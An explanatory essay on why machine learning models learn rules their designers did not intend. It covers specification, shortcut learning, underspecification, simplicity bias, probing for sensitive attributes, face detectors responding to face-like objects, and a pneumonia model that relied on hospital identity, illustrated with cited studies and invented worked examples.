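# How machine learning systems learn something other than what their designers intended

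## What designers intend and what a model learns

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Spam filters, speech recognisers and chatbots all use machine learning. The rule can differ from what the designers intended in three ways: the software may learn the wrong category, only part of the right one, or more than anyone meant it to. For example, a face detector, the software that draws a box around each face in a camera's viewfinder, may respond to cats and dogs as well as people. It may miss people in dim light. Or it may find human faces well but, in doing so, compute numbers from which somebody could work out the person's race or gender.

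A model can learn something its designers did not intend without any programming error in the ordinary sense. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

### How training works

The simplest version of the detector determines whether a photograph shows a human face. Designers gather many thousands of photographs and pay people to label each one "face" or "no face". They then choose a model, a mathematical function $f_\theta$ that turns a photograph $x$ into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the photograph shows a face. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, possibly millions of adjustable numbers. These start out random, so the model's first answers are no better than guesses.

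The loss is a formula that scores how wrong an answer is. A common choice charges $-\ln p$ when the label is "face" and $-\ln(1-p)$ when the label is "no face". If the model outputs 0.9 for a photograph with a face in it, the loss is about 0.11. If it outputs 0.1 for the same photograph, the loss is about 2.30, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. For $n$ photographs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the average loss is

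$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

and training is the search for parameters that make this number small. The learning algorithm calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower $L$. It moves each parameter a little way in the direction that lowers $L$, and then does the same again, many thousands of times.

Most current models are neural networks, which pass the input through successive layers of simple units. Their parameters are mainly "weights", the strengths of the connections between units. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an image model, the first layers might come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces. These features develop as the weights are adjusted, and nobody picks them by hand. The numbers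 that a layer computes from a photograph, before the model gives its answer, are a representation of that photograph. A representation might consist of several hundred numbers, while the answer is a single number, so the representation can hold a lot of information besides whether the photograph shows a face.

A low loss on the training photographs proves little, since a large enough model could memorise them. So the designers keep some labelled photographs out of training and test the finished model on those. They hope to see generalisation, which means good performance on cases that were not in the training data. If the test goes well, they put the detector into cameras, where it processes photographs that nobody has labelled.

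Barez and colleagues call this kind of held-out testing the default way to assess such systems, but they list reasons for caution. Contamination can inflate the score, even if the training data include just one copy of the test material. Engineers may also update a model after release, in which case the old test result describes a model that is no longer running. A more basic limit is that a held-out test measures performance only on photographs like the ones in the test. If the designers drew both the training and test sets from the same collection, the test will share whatever gaps the collection has.

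Designers often start with a model already trained on a very large and varied dataset, rather than with random parameters, and continue its training on a smaller, more specific dataset. This is called fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general-purpose model that developers train further on radiological images. Training for the new task starts from whatever the earlier training left in the parameters.

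### Intent, training signal and model

The loss refers to labels on particular photographs, not to what the designers want. Specification is the work of turning what they want into something a computer can optimise. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as conveying to a system what exactly its designers would like it to do. The brief gives the example of choosing the tiles that contain a traffic light in an online "are you human" puzzle, which is fairly easy to specify. For many other tasks, it reports, the nuances of an intention are hard to capture in mathematical language.

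Even "face" needs defining, because whether a face on a poster counts depends on the system's purpose. A camera's autofocus can treat it as a face, but a device that counts the people in a room should not. In *Learning by Design*, a method for documenting the choices behind a model, Enni and Assent (2021) ask developers to begin with a "high-level objective", a plain-language statement of what they intend. Ideally it covers the kind of data, the task, the reason for doing the task, and the setting in which people will use the model. They consider "detecting objects in images" too vague because it doesn't specify which objects, which images, or what purpose.

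Enni and Assent distinguish that declaration from the "optimisation objective", the formula by which the learning algorithm ranks one set of parameters above another. In their running example, an imagined system modelled on the image classifier AlexNet has the declared purpose of helping ordinary users sort pictures from social media. Its optimisation objective favours correct predictions across the training set, with a penalty to discourage the model from fitting that set too closely. The formula does not mention social media or its users. The developers expect ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures from websites, to resemble what people post, but the formula does not measure whether it does.

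The learner is the program that people write, and the model is what the learner produces from the data. Developers control the model only indirectly, through their design of the learner. Examples also leave a task under-specified, since many different rules fit the same labelled photographs. The model can therefore turn out differently from what developers intended.

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind drew much the same distinctions in different terms. According to MacSurfer's *Google's DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail*, they separated a system's "ideal" specification (what its creators imagine it could do) from its "design" specification (the function that training explicitly optimises) and its "revealed" specification (how it actually performs). For the face detector, the ideal specification is "respond to human faces in any light", the design specification is a set of labels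 plus the formula for $L$, and the revealed specification is how the camera actually responds to anything it is pointed at, including a dog.

DeepMind (2019) defined a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's intended functionality. By that definition, a model can have a bug even if its code is correct and its loss is close to zero. DeepMind also described research on checking models against a list of desired properties as well as against training and test sets.

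### The three failures as sets

Let $X$ be the set of all photographs the camera might take. The intended category $F$ is the subset of $X$ that the designers want the detector to respond to, here photographs of human faces in any light. The learned category $G$ is the subset that the trained model responds to, say every $x$ for which $f_\theta(x) \geq 0.5$. Perfect training would give $G = F$.

If the detector has learned the wrong category, the evidence is in $G \setminus F$, the cases inside $G$ but outside $F$. If $G$ includes animal faces, the detector has learned a broader category than intended, closer to "face" than to "human face". $G$ may also be an entirely different category that happens to overlap with $F$ in the designers' photographs.

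A model's learning is incomplete when it misses cases its designers wanted it to recognize. For example, a face detector that ignores human faces in dim light has learned only part of what its designers intended.

A few stray errors don't amount to either failure. Every detector sometimes mistakes a pattern of leaves for a person or misses somebody for no evident reason. Designers need to know whether the errors are concentrated in one kind of case, which they can find out only by scoring a slice separately. A slice is a subset of cases that share a condition, such as dim light.

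A model learns more than intended when it acquires information or behaviour that its task did not call for. The face detector's representation, for example, may contain information about the person's gender. This can happen even when $G = F$ and every answer is right. Comparing $F$ and $G$ does not reveal it, because both are sets of inputs and $G$ depends only on the model's final answers. Barez and colleagues stress that two models can have exactly the same $G$ and compute it quite differently.

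The nearest published term for learning more than intended is "overlearning". *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) uses it for a model that, while training for a seemingly simple objective, implicitly learns to recognise attributes that are outside the objective and sensitive for privacy or bias reasons. In the paper's example, a gender classifier for photographs of faces also learns to recognise races and individual identities. Learning more than intended is broader because it also covers surplus behaviour and harmless surplus information.

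Other authors classify these problems differently. Enni and Assent mention several ways a model can end up misaligned with its developers' intentions, including a high error rate, socially discriminatory decisions and reliance on unstable correlations. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) sort harms into six categories by where they arise, from data generation through the rest of the machine learning pipeline. They object to blaming everything on "biased data" because they think the phrase covers too many problems to help solve any of them. Their scheme suits someone who wants to repair the process, while sorting by result, as the three failures do, suits someone who wants to know what is wrong with a finished model. The borders between those three failures are open to dispute. For example, a detector that responds to pale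 skin would miss some people and mistake some mannequins for people, which could count as one failure or two.

### An invented test of a face detector

Suppose a designer tests a face detector on 2,000 held-out photographs, half of which show a human face.

| Slice | Photographs | Detector fires | Correct answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces, good light | 900 | 891 | 891 | 99% found |
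| Human faces, dim light | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60% found |
| Plain scenes | 950 | 9 | 941 | 0.9% false alarms |
| Animal faces | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% false alarms |
| All | 2,000 | 1,005 | 1,897 | 94.85% correct |

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 1,897 out of 2,000, or 94.85%. The two usual components of this score aren't very worrying either. Recall, the share of human faces that the detector finds, is 951 out of 1,000. The false alarm rate, the share of photographs without a human face that it wrongly flags, is 54 out of 1,000. Photographs of animal faces count towards this rate because the designers want the detector to find only human faces.

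The results differ greatly between slices. In dim light recall is 60%, which is incomplete learning. On animal faces the false alarm rate is 90%, which is learning the wrong category. These two slices make up 7.5% of the photographs and produce 85 of the 103 errors. Because they are small, the rates are uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from about 50% to 69% for recall in dim light, and from about 79% to 96% for false alarms on animals. Both intervals are still far from the figures for good light and plain scenes.

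The detector's overall accuracy also depends on the mix of photographs, which the designer chose. Suppose a customer mounts the same detector at a farm gate, where the four kinds of photograph are equally common. If its accuracy on each kind stayed the same, its overall accuracy would fall to about 67%.

The designer can't fix both kinds of error by moving the threshold from 0.5. Raising it can only shrink $G$, so some animal faces may drop out, but no missed human face can come in and more may be lost. Lowering it has the opposite effect. Google's *AI Outside In* illustrates this trade-off with airport security scanners, whose operators accept frequent false alarms because a missed threat is far worse than an unnecessary pat-down. It adds that the right balance depends on the system's purpose, since false alarms from a system that recommends preventive surgery could put people at needless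 risk. Changing the threshold lets the designer choose between errors, but it doesn't improve the model's ability to tell a dog from a person in the dark.

### What a probe can detect

Suppose the designer now takes the same detector's representation of each of the 1,000 human faces and labels it with the person's gender. She keeps the detector's parameters fixed and trains a probe, a small classifier that reads an attribute from a model's representation, on some of the labelled representations. She then tests the probe on the rest. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes the probe as a function $g$ that maps $f_l(x)$, the representation of $x$ at layer $l$, to a property $z$. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off.

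In this fictional case, the probe identifies gender correctly 85% of the time, which none of the scores in the table showed. A detector that got all 2,000 answers right could give the same probe result.

Whether 85% is impressive depends on the baseline. If half of the faces are women's, guessing would score 50%, so the probe has clearly detected something, but if 85% are men's, a probe that always answered "man" would do just as well. A stricter baseline is the score of a probe on a network with random parameters. Belinkov reports several studies in which even random features captured significant information, so only the margin over that baseline is evidence of what the network learned in training. The probe should also be simple, because a complicated one may compute the attribute itself or memorise its examples, and its score would then reflect the probe rather than the network.

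A more common mistake is to conclude from a probe's success that the detector *uses* gender to find faces. According to Belinkov, a main limitation of probing is that a probe may read information the model doesn't rely on. In one study he reviews, every example in the original model's training data had the same value of a property, so the property was useless for the task, but a probe could still learn to predict it from the model's representation.

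To find out whether the detector relies on gender, the designer has to intervene. Barez and colleagues describe a procedure with the name "amnesic probing". If $h$ is the representation and $w$ is the direction along which a linear probe reads gender, she replaces $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

which removes the component along $w$, and then checks whether the detector finds faces any worse. If it does, the information probably mattered to the task, provided that the removal did not damage anything else. If it doesn't, the question stays open, because the network may hold the same information in a second place.

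For privacy, though, it may not matter whether the detector uses gender, because anyone with access to the representation can still read gender from it. Barez and colleagues therefore consider checking for encoded sensitive information an appropriate use of a probe. A high score is stronger evidence that the information is present than a low score is that it is absent, since the probe may be too simple to extract it.

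## Why training data leave the learned rule open

Training labels give the right answer only for the photographs in the training set. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts are enough to describe a photograph, such as whether it contains an oval and whether the scene is indoors. These facts allow 1,024 descriptions. If the training set covers 1,000 of them, a rule could answer "face" or "no face" for each of the other 24. That leaves $2^{24}$ rules, about 16.8 million, that make no mistakes in training but differ from one another on the remaining descriptions. Real photographs have millions of pixels, so a training set covers a far smaller share of the possibilities.

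Training still produces one model, although others fit the data equally well. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define inductive biases as the properties of a learning algorithm that determine which model it returns for a given dataset. "Bias" here doesn't imply unfairness. Without some inductive bias a learner could not generalise, because nothing in the 1,000 labelled cases favours either answer for the other 24.

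Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trace inductive bias to four sources. The architecture, meaning the pattern of connections between a network's units, makes some rules easier to learn than others. The training data contain some cues and lack others. The usual classification loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, because little loss then remains. The fourth source is the optimisation method, in which large steps favour simple patterns that many examples share, while small steps make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise.

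### A network that sorted stars by location

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than random guessing when the objects appeared in other places. It had learned to classify by location, although people usually classify these pictures by shape.

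The paper uses this example to explain how it sorts rules into four nested sets. The outermost set contains every possible rule, including useless ones. The second contains the rules that fit the training pictures, and the third contains those that also pass the ordinary test, on new pictures from the same source. Some of these are shortcuts, which fail when the pictures change systematically. The innermost set contains the intended solution, which still works after such changes.

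| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout | Changed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Look up a memorised training picture | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Go by location | Works | Works | Fails when objects move |
| Count white pixels (moons are smaller) | Works | Works | Fails when sizes vary |
| Go by shape | Works | Works | Works |

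An i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test uses new pictures from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses systematically different pictures. No i.i.d. test can distinguish between the last three rules in the table. For the face detector, a shortcut is a learned category $G$ that agrees with the intended category $F$ on the kinds of photograph the designers collected but differs from it on other kinds.

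Counting pixels would have worked as well as location, but the system may have learned location because it leaves a wider gap between the classes. This explanation is only a conjecture. If the objects are white on a black background, either rule takes a single weighted sum. The location rule adds the brightness of the top-right and bottom-left quarters and subtracts the brightness of the other two, while the counting rule adds up all the white pixels. A star of 300 white pixels and a moon of 200 score +300 and −200 by location, a gap of 500, but 300 and 200 by count, a gap of 100.

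The network was fully connected, so each unit in its first layer had a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so it responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern appears. Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the location shortcut. But it wouldn't have ruled out counting white pixels. The choice of architecture can supply one piece of information missing from the data (here, that location is irrelevant) without supplying the others.

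### A background cue in numbers

Suppose the designers of the face detector collect 10,000 training photographs, half of which show a human face. They took all the face photographs indoors and all the others outdoors. Compare two rules:

- The face rule answers "face" if there is a human face.
- The cue rule answers "face" if the scene is indoors.

Both rules make zero errors in training and would make zero errors on held-out photographs from the same collection, so neither the training loss nor the test score gives grounds for choosing between them.

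Now suppose the cue matches the label in only 9,900 of the photographs. The face rule still makes no errors and the cue rule makes 100, or 1%. On 2,000 held-out photographs it would make about 20 mistakes and score 99%, which many designers would accept. But if the customer uses the detector where faces are as common outdoors as indoors, the cue carries no information. Let $q$ be the share of photographs taken indoors, and suppose that half of all photographs show a face. The cue rule's error rate is then

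$$q \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-q) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever the value of $q$. The face rule's error rate is still zero.

The 100 exceptions add only a little to the cue rule's training loss. A detector that always outputs 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. If it learns only the cue, and outputs 0.99 indoors and 0.01 outdoors, the loss falls to 0.056. Learning the cue therefore removes 92% of the loss, and only the other 8% depends on telling faces from backgrounds. When the cue no longer predicts faces, the same detector is wrong half the time with 99% confidence, and its average loss rises to 2.31, much higher than if it always output 0.5.

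The comparison so far assumes a perfect face rule, but no real face rule is perfect. If blur and odd angles make it wrong on 2% of the training photographs, the cue rule has the lower error. Training that succeeds in minimising errors would then favour the cue rule, and more photographs from the same source wouldn't help.

### Models with the same score and different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes structural failures from underspecification. In a structural failure, using the unwanted cue improves the model's score on held-out data from the training source, so repeating the training should produce the same defect each time. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on such data. Two runs of the same program may then produce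 models that follow different rules, and the designers can't tell from the test scores which rule their model follows.

One of D'Amour and colleagues' simplest examples is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not the two parameters separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.15$ with $D = 20$ both give growth of 0.1 a day, so they fit the early counts equally well. But in the standard model, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 30% at the peak of the second. In their simulation, the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of $D$ at which the algorithm started its search.

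Nobody can write out the equivalent neural networks by hand, so the researchers trained the same model many times and changed only small details, usually the random seed, a number that determines the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. They confirmed that the models' ordinary test scores were close, then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. They examined how much the stress-test scores varied, whether ordinary scores predicted this variation, and whether it reflected systematic differences between the models rather than chance.

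In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Scores on the ordinary test did not reliably predict which copies would handle such corruptions best.

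The random seed explains only a small part of this failure, though. Pixelation lowered the networks' scores by about 56 points on average, and a typical network's drop differed from that average by only two or three points. Most of the weakness was common to all 50 networks, so it must have come from things they shared, such as the data, the architecture and the training method.

The spread between models was more striking in language. D'Amour and colleagues trained five versions of BERT, a language model from Google, and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well on the ordinary test, where their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The stress test measured whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation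 between these results and the actual share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others.

They also fine-tuned BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The models' accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but their correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On both tasks, a model's ordinary score had little relation to its reliance on gender, so models did not need a strong gender shortcut to perform well.

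The medical results are more tentative. The performance of ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test. The unfamiliar camera's sample was smaller, but that would not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). D'Amour and colleagues also tested how much ten copies of a skin condition classifier varied within each of four skin types. They found a sign of systematic variation in only one (p = 0.03), and they describe the analysis as exploratory. With four independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time.

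Teney and colleagues give underspecification a formal definition. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all models that a given architecture can produce. Its degree of underspecification is

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{H}')}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{H})}$$

where "vol" means volume and $\mathcal{H}'$ is the largest subset of $\mathcal{H}$ that meets three conditions:

- Every model in it has a training loss below a small number $\epsilon_{\text{tr}}$.
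- Every model in it has a loss below a small number $\epsilon_{\text{val}}$ on held-out data from the same source.
- Any two models in it give different answers to nearly every out-of-distribution input.

On a yes-or-no task, no three models can meet the last condition if it is taken literally. If model A disagrees with B on nearly every photograph, and B disagrees with C on nearly every photograph, then A and C must mostly agree. In practice, Teney and colleagues use a looser version, in which they train several models together and penalize any two whose answers change in response to the same small changes to an input. A second penalty keeps the models from meeting this condition through changes that never occur in natural images. The more models they can train under these constraints, the more underspecified the task is. In one example, three models gave identical answers to most questions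 about a set of images while relying on different parts of the images.

The paper also describes an "underspecification gap", the difference between the information in a dataset and the information required to perform the task as desired. Filling this gap requires knowledge of the task. For instance, a model that recognises birds should rely on shape rather than background texture, but a model that recognises traffic signs may sensibly prioritise colour.

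### The bias towards simple rules

Neural networks tend to fit their training data with simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias. Researchers often use it to explain why large networks generalise instead of merely memorising. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) examined its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that best separates the classes using that feature alone, with a single straight line being the simplest.

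In one experiment, researchers joined small images in pairs, one above the other. In one class a handwritten 0 was above a car, and in the other a handwritten 1 was above a truck. Four standard image networks, each trained on 50,000 of these pairs, reached 100% accuracy. To find out which half the networks relied on, the researchers randomised one half of each test image at a time and left the other half matched to its label. Randomising the vehicles did not change the accuracy, but randomising the digits reduced it to chance. The vehicles were informative too, since a network trained on them alone could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

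The digits were also the more accurate cue, so this doesn't quite establish a bias. In a second experiment, the researchers made the simple feature less accurate. It predicted the label 95% of the time, while several complex features predicted it every time. Networks trained on all the features scored about 95% and relied only on the simple one. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones and scored 100%. The networks could therefore learn the better rule, but they didn't while the simple feature was present. This was true across the training settings the researchers tried.

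It is less clear how far the result extends to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias use partly artificial datasets because researchers lack a general definition of a feature. The effect also occurs in newer designs. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that transformers, the architecture behind most current chatbots, have a simplicity bias so extreme that researchers can construct noisy datasets from which the models fail to learn.

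More data can overcome the bias, according to Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts: the rule itself, and the corrections needed where the rule predicts the labels badly. For $N$ training examples the total length in bits is, apart from a constant,

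$$L(p) + N\,d(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of rule $p$ and $d(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label. With few examples the first term dominates and a short rule wins. With many examples accuracy matters more. A complex face rule overtakes a simple cue rule at

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{face}} - L_{\text{cue}}}{d_{\text{cue}} - d_{\text{face}}}$$

Suppose the face rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the cue rule and makes no errors. If the cue matches the label 99% of the time, $d_{\text{cue}}$ is about 0.081 bits and the crossover comes at about 124,000 photographs. If it matches 90% of the time, $d_{\text{cue}}$ is about 0.469 bits and the crossover comes at about 21,000. If it always matches, $d_{\text{cue}}$ is zero and the crossover never comes. Designers may therefore gain more by collecting exceptions to the cue than by collecting more photographs with the same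 match rate.

Past a certain point, though, extra data can make a model less robust. Some cues, such as marks that reveal where an image came from, are complicated but slightly improve accuracy in the training conditions. With enough data, the shortest description of the training data will include these cues, and the model may fail in a new place. With less data, simplicity bias keeps the model from using them.

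Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with three cues: the digit's shape, a colour that partly matched the label, and a small watermark that was informative but hard to learn. As the amount of data grew, the trained networks used the features in the order the theory predicts. The dataset was again partly artificial, and the theory describes an ideal learner, so the theory doesn't give the crossover point for a commercial face detector.

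Whether a preference for simple rules helps depends on the task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks for which the simplicity bias of a common type of network is not the best choice. This bias can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) attributes performance gaps between groups to differences in how complex each group is for the model.

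### Whether larger models and broader data help

Making a model larger does not help separate two rules that both have zero error. Broader data can separate them if it includes enough cases where the cue and the label don't match. Geirhos and colleagues doubted in 2020 that scale alone would supply those cases, since even very large datasets have systematic gaps.

Besides ResNet-50, D'Amour and colleagues tested a larger network that had trained on about 300 million images before fine-tuning on ImageNet. It averaged 46.2% accuracy on images with altered contrast, compared with 9.1% for ResNet-50, so the combination of size and broad pretraining came with much better performance. But accuracy still varied among copies that differed only in their fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on these images, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

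A much larger comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), tested 194 public models that match images with written descriptions. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters and between them used 24 training datasets. Each model did three tasks without further training. The first was ordinary ImageNet classification. The second was telling blonde from non-blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, where gender is a misleading cue. The third was telling city cars from country cars in composite images with two misleading cues, the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow. The hair and car tasks were scored by worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of label and cues it handled worst.

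| Rank correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | Hair, one cue | Cars, two cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at ordinary classification, but model size was almost unrelated to how well they resisted two misleading cues at once. The amount of training data still helped predict this resistance. Two models with ImageNet scores of 83.1% and 83.0% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on the car images, so the ImageNet score was a poor basis for choosing between them.

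Correlations across such a varied collection could reflect other differences between the models, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On the cars, its worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, but it was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13. These results are good evidence that increasing size doesn't reliably improve worst-group accuracy, but only weak evidence that it reduces it.

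The researchers attribute gains of up to 25 points on the cars to careful selection of training data. That figure compares the average scores of models trained on two datasets of similar size, one curated and one unfiltered, but the models also differed in architecture. In another comparison from the same study, models trained on a filtered dataset of about a billion images averaged 62.0% on the cars, the same as models trained on an unfiltered dataset of that size. On hair, the models trained on the filtered dataset did better, with 81.1% compared to 52.7%. Filtering may remove one misleading association and leave another in place.

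The largest model in this comparison is small by current standards, and the study included no proprietary systems. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 124 misleading associations found in realistic images. Even the best models of mid-2025 often relied on these associations. Neither study covers the most capable systems of late 2026.

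## Learning the wrong category

A face detector may learn a category that is too broad and respond to animals as well as people. Or it may respond to a proxy, something that accompanied human faces in the training photographs, such as an indoor background.

### Face-like objects and animal faces

People see faces in wall sockets, clouds and burnt toast, which psychologists call pareidolia. *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) tests whether face detectors do the same. Its dataset contains about five thousand web images of objects in which people see a face, with a box drawn around each illusory face. It excludes any image that contains a real human or animal face. The paper tests two versions of RetinaFace, a leading detector trained on WIDER FACE, a varied collection of photographs of people.

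The score was average precision, which is high only if a detector finds most of the boxes and reports few faces elsewhere. Here a high score means the detector responds to face-like objects, so designers of a human face detector would want a low score. The researchers also fine-tuned the detectors on other kinds of face and tested them again.

| Fine-tuning data | Smaller version (MobileNet) | Larger version (ResNet50) |
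|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Face-like objects | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal faces and face-like objects | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Detectors trained only on human faces missed most of the objects. Further training on human faces barely changed this, so the rise after training on animals came from the animals, not the extra training. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that animal faces roughly doubled the score and closed about half of the gap to a detector trained on the objects themselves. But the score rose by a factor of only 1.7 in the smaller version, closing 29% of the gap, and by a factor of 4.3 in the larger one, closing 50%.

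The animal photographs covered 334 species. A rule that fits all of them can't depend much on skin, hair or human proportions, so it probably relies on a looser pattern of eyes above a nose and mouth, which a wall socket can match. In line with this, the detector's representations of animal faces and face-like objects clustered together, apart from those of human faces. But that detector had been trained to treat both animals and objects as faces, which may have caused the clustering.

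A real detector is therefore much more selective about objects than the invented detector in the earlier test was about animals. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, ran RetinaFace on the same collection, and it accepted about 1% of the face-like regions. It accepted 2.5% of those that people saw as human-like and 0.7% of the others. Neither study reports how often the unmodified detector accepts real animals.

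Hamilton and colleagues also modelled which surfaces set off false alarms. Imagine a template with four regions, for two eyes, a nose and a mouth. The detector fires if each region contains exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the other three kinds. If features of each kind turn up at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per region, one region passes with probability $\lambda e^{-4\lambda}$ and all four pass with probability

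$$P = \lambda^4 e^{-16\lambda}$$

This is close to zero for a blank wall, which has too few features, and for gravel, which has too many. It peaks at $\lambda = 1/4$. In the researchers' tests with random noise images, volunteers and the fine-tuned detectors both found the most faces at medium complexity.

### Loose boundaries and hard negatives

A negative example, here a training photograph labelled "no face", helps only if it rules out something the model might otherwise accept. Suppose a detector scores each photograph for how face-like it is. Human faces score from 8 to 10, animal faces from 5 to 7, and landscapes from 0 to 2. If the training set contains only people and landscapes, any cut-off between 2 and 8 makes no errors on it. Training might put the cut-off at 5, and the detector would then accept nearly every animal face. Adding another million landscapes would not narrow the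 range of possible cut-offs, but adding a few hundred animal faces labelled "no face" would narrow it to between 7 and 8.

Negatives like these animal faces are "hard", meaning that the current model accepts or nearly accepts them. They also influence training more than easy negatives do. Let $z$ be the model's raw score, which it converts to a probability by $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For a negative example the loss is $-\ln(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to $z$ is $p$. A dog at $p = 0.9$ therefore pushes the score down 900 times as strongly as a landscape at $p = 0.001$.

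To find hard negatives, designers can run a partly trained detector on a large collection of photographs without people, add the highest-scoring false alarms to the training set labeled "no face", and train again. They can repeat this until new false alarms become rare. The new examples can teach the model to use features it had ignored, such as fur or the position of the ears, which raising the threshold cannot do.

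The method has risks. If somebody overlooks a small human face in the background of a "no face" photograph, the detector will probably give that photograph a high score. The search will then select it, and training will teach the detector to miss people. Hard negatives also come only from the kinds of photograph that the designers thought to search. They help only if the designers want the detector to ignore animals, whereas the designers of a pet camera would give the same photographs the opposite label.

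Hamilton and colleagues used animals only as positive examples. Since animals and face-like objects seem to share features, training a detector to reject animals might also make it reject more of those objects, but they did not test this.

### A pneumonia model that recognised hospitals

A proxy may be unrelated to how the intended category looks. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) examined this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and an Indiana hospital network. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

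The researchers trained convolutional networks on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai, and from both. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on both scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

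Even within the two familiar sources, the 0.931 was misleading. The same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the mixture because knowing the hospital helps to rank one hospital's patients above the other's. If $a$ is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and $b$ is the share of all other images that do, ranking by hospital alone gives

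$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

In the full collection $a$ is 0.915 and $b$ is 0.201, which gives about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test images for a rule that ignored the X-rays.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five training sets. Each set contained 10,000 patients from each source and had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the sources changed.

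| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
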